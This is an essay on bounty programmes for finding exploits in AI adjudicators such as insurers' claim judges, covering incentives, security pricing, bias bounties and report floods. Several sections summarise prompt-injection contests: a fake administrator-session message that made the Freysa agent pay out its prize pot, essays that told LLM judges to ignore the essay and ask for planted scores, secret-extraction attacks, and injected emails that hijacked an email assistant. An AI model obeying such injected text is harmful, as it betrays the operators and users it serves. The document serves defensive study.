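| 2,000 | $70,000 | $65,000 worse off |
| 10,000 | $350,000 | $345,000 worse off |

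A patient with one claim would gladly report a weakness for $5,000, but a firm with 10,000 claims would lose $350,000 by doing so. The bounty therefore attracts outsiders much better than it attracts firms that file many claims.

The insurer could in principle pay the firm enough to report the phrase. The phrase costs the insurer about $50 in wrong payments per doubtful claim, or $500,000 over 10,000 such claims, so even a $350,000 bounty would be cheaper than doing nothing. But paying the firm to stop cheating would give it a strong incentive to look for another phrase.

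A small bounty can still hurt the billing company, because outsiders may find and report the same phrase. If their reports raise the monthly chance of a repair from 5% to 20%, the company's expected earnings from the phrase fall from $140,000 to $35,000. Finding a phrase costs $80,000 on average when only one search in four succeeds, so the company would do better not to search. How much the chance of a repair actually rises depends on how often people rediscover the same phrase.

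The bounty can also tempt the firm's own staff. Somebody has to put the phrase into thousands of letters, and $5,000 may be a lot of money to a clerk who does this for a salary rather than a share of the $350,000.

People who don't yet have an exploit must also consider the cost of finding one. If that cost is $80,000, no outsider would search for an exploit to earn a $5,000 bounty. If a test copy cuts the cost of each search to $1,000, finding an exploit costs $4,000 on average, and the bounty just covers it. Providing the copy therefore makes searching profitable for outsiders, which would otherwise require a bounty above $80,000. But if there is a 30% chance that somebody else reports the exploit first and gets the bounty, its expected value falls to $3,500, which is less than the cost of finding the exploit.

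Resale is the main threat to this arrangement. An outsider who finds the phrase could sell it to the large firm for $100,000, and the firm would still make a large profit. But the bounty makes such a deal harder, because the seller could take the firm's money and then also report the phrase. A firm that expects this will offer less or refuse to buy.

### The price of a flaw as a measure of security

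In the early 2000s the computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed measuring a system's security by the reward needed to get someone to report a new flaw. The maker offers a reward and raises it until somebody reports a flaw. If nobody reports one for $10,000 but somebody does for $20,000, an attacker would probably have had to spend about $20,000 to get one. Customers could then compare products by this price, as a university might compare two language tests.

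It is useful for an adjudicator to compare the reward with what an exploit would earn. An unclaimed reward of $20,000 is reassuring if no claimant could make more than a few thousand dollars from a weakness. It is much less reassuring if a firm could make $350,000, because that firm wouldn't give up an exploit for $20,000. The reward also has to attract capable people. If nobody has heard of it, it can go unclaimed for years even though the AI judge has many weaknesses.

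Schechter's measure depends on the lowest price at which someone will actually sell a flaw, but companies choose the rewards they advertise. A change in those rewards may therefore reflect a company's budget or workload as much as the difficulty of finding a flaw. According to SecurityWeek, some of Google's rewards for flaws in its Chrome browser are now a tenth of what they were, after a surge of AI-driven reports. OpenAI raised its rewards in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the midpoints of OpenAI's reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average.

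### Freysa's rising prize

A game in November 2024 came close to this kind of auction by accident. An AI agent called Freysa controlled a pot of cryptocurrency and had instructions never to hand it over. Anyone could pay to send it a message. The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* reports that the first message cost $10, each later one cost 0.78% more than the last, and 70% of the fees went into the prize. After 482 messages from 195 players, somebody won $47,316.

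The winner wrote a message that imitated the start of a new administrator session. In it, they told the agent that its function for approving transfers was meant for incoming money, then offered a $100 contribution. The agent called the function and paid out the whole pot.

The last message cost about $449, so it was worth sending for anyone who thought it had more than about a 1 in 105 chance of winning. But the final prize is a poor estimate of what the exploit cost to find. The prize grew with the number of attempts, so it may have attracted a more skilful player. Or the winner may just have been the first to think of the exploit.

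Willison (2024), in *0xfreysa/agent*, notes that anyone could inspect the instructions and source code, and is sceptical of such challenges when the prompt is hidden. Openness makes the result easier to interpret, because hiding the prompt can protect a system that would fail as soon as somebody learned the prompt. It also let players rehearse elsewhere and pay only for their best attempt.

The makers then ran a second round with a $20 limit on the fee, and a player won $12,920 in a similar way. They hadn't fixed the weakness that the first winner revealed. An operator that pays for a report but doesn't act on it is worse off than before if the report becomes public.

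### Essays written to split the judges

A contest on the data science site Kaggle, called "LLMs: You Can't Please Them All", was closer to adjudication. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) describes how entrants wrote short essays for several LLM judges to mark, and did better the more the judges disagreed. The winning entry began with a string of rare words such as "countercondemnation". It then told the judge to ignore the essay, asked for a score of 0, and then asked for the output of a fake computer command that suggested a 9. Judges that followed different instructions would presumably give very different marks.

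Maloyan and Namiot's results don't support their view that the rare words may overload the model and make it more obedient. Against two Gemma models, a plain instruction succeeded 57.5% and 66.7% of the time, compared with 48.7% and 55.5% for an instruction preceded by rare words. The words may have helped in the contest for some other reason, or they may not have helped at all.

A real claimant wants a high score from every judge, not an essay that gets a 9 from one and a 0 from another. The contest therefore produced good evidence that different things fool different judges, but weaker evidence about how to get high scores from a whole panel. An insurer should likewise expect to get the kind of exploit it pays for. If it rewards any change in the verdict, it will receive many edits that only get claims rejected. Those edits can help it find unfair denials but won't help it stop the billing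 company.

### Every defence broken at least once

A 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, paid people to defend models as well as to attack them. Teams wrote instructions and filters to stop GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 from revealing a six-character secret, and other teams then tried to extract it. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, report that attackers broke all 44 defences at least once, and that 4% of their 137,063 conversations succeeded. Both models are now very old, so the result is weak evidence of how well a current model would resist.

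The contest's design is still useful. A model that refuses every request never reveals a secret, so the organisers tested whether each defended model could still answer ordinary questions. They accepted only 44 of the 72 defences submitted. An insurer that repairs a weakness in its claims system should likewise check that valid claims still pass.

In the attack phase, attackers could first practice as much as they liked by talking to a defended model that held random secrets. They then had a limited number of scored attempts to extract a fixed secret. A bounty could work the same way, with unlimited practice on old claims followed by a few scored tests on hidden ones.

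### Attacking, repairing and attacking again

Microsoft went further in its LLMail-Inject contest by repairing the defences and inviting people to attack them again. Contestants wrote an email to a fictional user whose AI assistant could read and send messages. They succeeded if their email got past the defences and made the assistant send a message the user hadn't asked for. The first round ran from December 2024 to February 2025, and Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* gives its prize pool as $10,000. Contestants made 370,724 attempts in that round, and fewer than 1% succeeded.

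*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) also reports that successful teams made an average of 89 attempts before their first success against software that classified the email's text, and 506 against a language model that looked for attacks. The number of attempts varied enormously, and a few persistent teams may have raised the averages a lot. The averages are still more useful than the success rate for estimating K, because a team that succeeds once in 500 cheap attempts has found an exploit despite its low success rate.

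For the second round, the organisers improved several defences and added a blocklist of earlier attacks and paraphrases of them. Contestants made 90,916 more attempts for a share of $6,000. Nobody got past the full set of defences when the assistant ran on GPT-4o mini. Abdelnabi and colleagues changed so many things at once that they can't tell which improvement mattered most. But the result is encouraging for bounties, because the organisers had used the first round's attacks to prepare for the second.

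Prizes for the two rounds totaled $16,000 for 461,640 attempts, or about 3.5 cents per attempt. Contestants evidently had reasons besides money to take part, and several told Microsoft they had enjoyed it or learned a lot. An insurer might have to pay more, since fewer people are likely to reword letters about physiotherapy in their free time.

Contests also differ from real cases in ways that affect the results. Failed attempts carried no penalty, and Microsoft told contestants which defences they faced, so their success may overstate the danger. On the other hand, the winner of the first round complained that they could not read the assistant's replies, whereas a real attacker could do so with their own account. A claimant who stands to earn $350,000 will also work harder than someone competing for part of a $10,000 pool. The best remedy is to make the bounty resemble the real task, with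 the operator's actual model, realistic files and the kind of answer that claimants receive.

### What AI companies pay for

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026, is the nearest thing to a bounty on a deployed adjudicator. It covers agent hijacking and ways to evade account suspensions and bans, which are decisions about who gets access. It isn't clear how many of those decisions an AI makes, and the programme doesn't list wrongful bans as a problem it pays for. The journalist Tom Quinn reports payouts of up to $7,500. The company's bounty for ordinary security flaws pays up to $172,000 with bonuses.

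The programme excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. OpenAI runs separate contests for the most dangerous kinds. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all five questions about biological dangers. A comparable contest for an adjudicator would offer a prize for one phrase that worked on many claims, which a billing company would also want to find.

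### Paying for bias and patching it automatically

Some programmes reward people for finding unfair treatment by AI systems. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) reports five, found in a search in November 2024. All were run by American organisations, with prize pools between $7,000 and $24,000, and none concerned grades, claims or disputes. Twitter ran the first in 2021, on software that cropped photographs. Its judges gave more points to harms that affected more people, which discourages people from looking for harms to small groups. An exam company that paid by the number of candidates affected would get few reports of unfair marking of candidates with a rare accent.

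Twitter relied on written submissions and human judges. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, propose checking submissions and repairing the model automatically. A tester submits one program, g, that picks out a group of cases the model handles badly, and another, h, that gives better verdicts on that group. Requiring h excludes complaints about cases nobody could decide, such as blurred photographs.

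The operator runs both programs on hidden cases with known answers. If they improve the verdicts enough, it patches the model f as follows:

f<sub>new</sub>(x) = h(x) if x is in the group, and f(x) otherwise.

The overall error rate then falls by μ × Δ, where μ is the group's share of all cases and Δ is the fall in the error rate within it. Suppose an insurer's model is wrong on 20% of claims. A tester notices that it is wrong on 40% of claims made in handwritten letters, which are 5% of all claims. She writes a program that is wrong on only 10% of them. Using her program for those claims lowers the overall error rate by 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5 percentage points, to 18.5%.

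If the insurer pays $10,000 for each percentage point, she earns $15,000. The total bill can't exceed $200,000, because the error rate can't fall below zero. Nobody can make money by reporting the same problem again in different words, since the patch has already removed it. Where two groups overlap, a patch might undo part of an earlier one, so the method checks for this and sends the affected cases back to an earlier version of the model.

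Under the published formula, the guarantee requires roughly 5.5 million cases with known answers to check 1,000 reports for overall improvements of about five percentage points with 95% confidence. More refined techniques would require fewer cases, and a smaller set may be good enough in practice. But even an insurer with millions of old claims will have reliable answers for only a small share of them.

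Globus-Harris and colleagues tried a simplified version in which 83 students in 36 teams improved predictions from census data. One of the best teams cut the error rate from 28.0% to 16.7% with 15 accepted patches. Nearly all of the improvement came from the first two patches, which replaced the model with separate ones for men and women. The original model must have been poor, so an operator with a good model should expect smaller gains. Teams that combined their own ideas with automated searches did better than teams that used only automated searches.

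The method has a serious gap, because it measures errors on cases that the operator already has, and a new exploit doesn't appear in any of them. If no old claim contains the billing company's phrase, μ is zero and so is the payment. The operator can fix this by accepting edits as well as groups, and applying each edit to the hidden cases, as the insurer with the test copy would. A simple automatic patch for a fixed phrase is to delete it before the judge reads the letter. But that won't stop a synonym, and a tester can't easily write a program that judges medical need better than the insurer's model does.

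### A flood of worthless reports

Programs that pay bounties for software flaws are receiving many poor reports because AI makes reports easy to write. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says submissions to Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounties for others, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most were false or poor. Google has suspended its bounty for open-source software, which paid up to $31,337. Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, reports that the vast majority of the automated submissions weren't valid.

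An adjudicator's operator can deal with this more easily, because software can test most reports. Kota puts the cost of one AI resolver at half a cent per verdict. At that price, running an edit and a neutral comparison on 200 claims each would cost $2. The insurer could also ask for a $20 deposit and return it if the edit works. Only successful edits would reach the person who checks the merits. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* describes a similar shift at Google, which now favours reports with concrete proof and, ideally, a suggested fix.

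Valid reports can be a burden too. According to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, a programme that rewards people for finding flaws in open-source software stopped paying because flaws were being found faster than they could be fixed. An insurer in that position can fix the exploits with the largest effect first and lower the bounty for small ones until it catches up.

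Duplicate reports are harder to handle fairly. Bounties generally pay only the first person to report a flaw, so the more people search, the less each can expect to earn. Splitting the money among everyone who reports the flaw before it is repaired would reduce the risk of searching for nothing, but one person could then collect several shares by reporting under different names. Paying only the first is probably the better rule. Duplicates are still useful to the operator, because if five strangers find a flaw in a month, claimants are likely to find it too.

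### Publication that teaches attackers

Anyone can use an exploit once it is published, and even old exploits can help people find new ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues released 208,095 attack prompts from Microsoft's contest. They also had GPT-5.4 sort the successful attacks from the second round into 12 types of technique and write 500 new attacks. Of these, 90 worked on GPT-5.4 mini and 10 on GPT-5.2, though the researchers didn't try to improve the ones that failed.

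The same collection lets other operators test their judges and train them to resist. Whether publication does more good than harm depends mostly on whether operators can fix a weakness before others exploit it. An insurer can change its instructions in a day, while a small school that bought an essay marker may not update it for years. A reasonable compromise is to publish the type of weakness and the size of its effect after the repair, and to give the exact wording only to other operators and researchers. But if a weakness has caused wrongful denials or low marks, the people affected need enough detail to appeal, even if this helps a few cheats.

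### Weaknesses with no repair

When OpenAI opened its first bounty in 2023, it excluded problems with its models' behaviour. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes OpenAI's explanation that these are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". This objection still has force because nobody knows how to make an AI judge ignore all bad arguments while listening to good ones. An insurer might therefore pay for many reports and be able to fix very few of the problems they describe.

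The operator of an adjudicator has more options than the maker of a chatbot, though, because it also controls the procedure around the model. If a certain kind of argument keeps changing the model's verdicts, an insurer can send claims that depend on that argument to a person, take the disputed fact from medical records, or stop using the model for that kind of claim. Even if the insurer does nothing, it now knows roughly what the weakness costs. A quirk that changes 2% of verdicts on $500 claims costs an average of $10 per doubtful claim, and the insurer may decide to accept that cost.

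An organization should pay testers even for weaknesses it cannot repair. If it paid only for those it could repair, it could avoid paying by calling a weakness irreparable, and testers would stop looking for the weaknesses that matter most.

### Operators that profit from errors

A bounty works only if the operator wants to hear about its mistakes. An insurer has good reason to pay for reports of phrases that get bad claims approved, but much less reason to pay for a report that angry letters lead its AI judge to reject valid claims. Those rejections save it money unless the patient appeals. If the insurer rewards only the first kind of report, each repair will tend to make the judge stricter, and the bounty may leave honest patients worse off.

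An insurer that decides which reports qualify has a motive to reject them, because paying for one means admitting a fault. It would have less discretion if it agreed in advance to an automatic test on hidden claims. Alternatively, somebody else could run the bounty. Kucenko and colleagues reproduce a list of design options from the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against harmful AI. One option is a programme that accepts reports about organisations that haven't agreed to take part. However, outsiders would then have no test copy and would again have to wait weeks for each answer.

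A regulator could solve that problem by requiring insurers to supply a copy. Medicare is well placed to try this in its WISeR pilot, where private companies earn money from denials and the agency already audits their decisions. It could keep a hidden set of old requests, pay people who find irrelevant edits that change a company's verdict in either direction, and deduct the bounty from that company's fee. The agency would need to know the right answer for each request, and doctors don't always agree on whether a patient needed an injection, so it could start with requests on which several independent doctors agreed.
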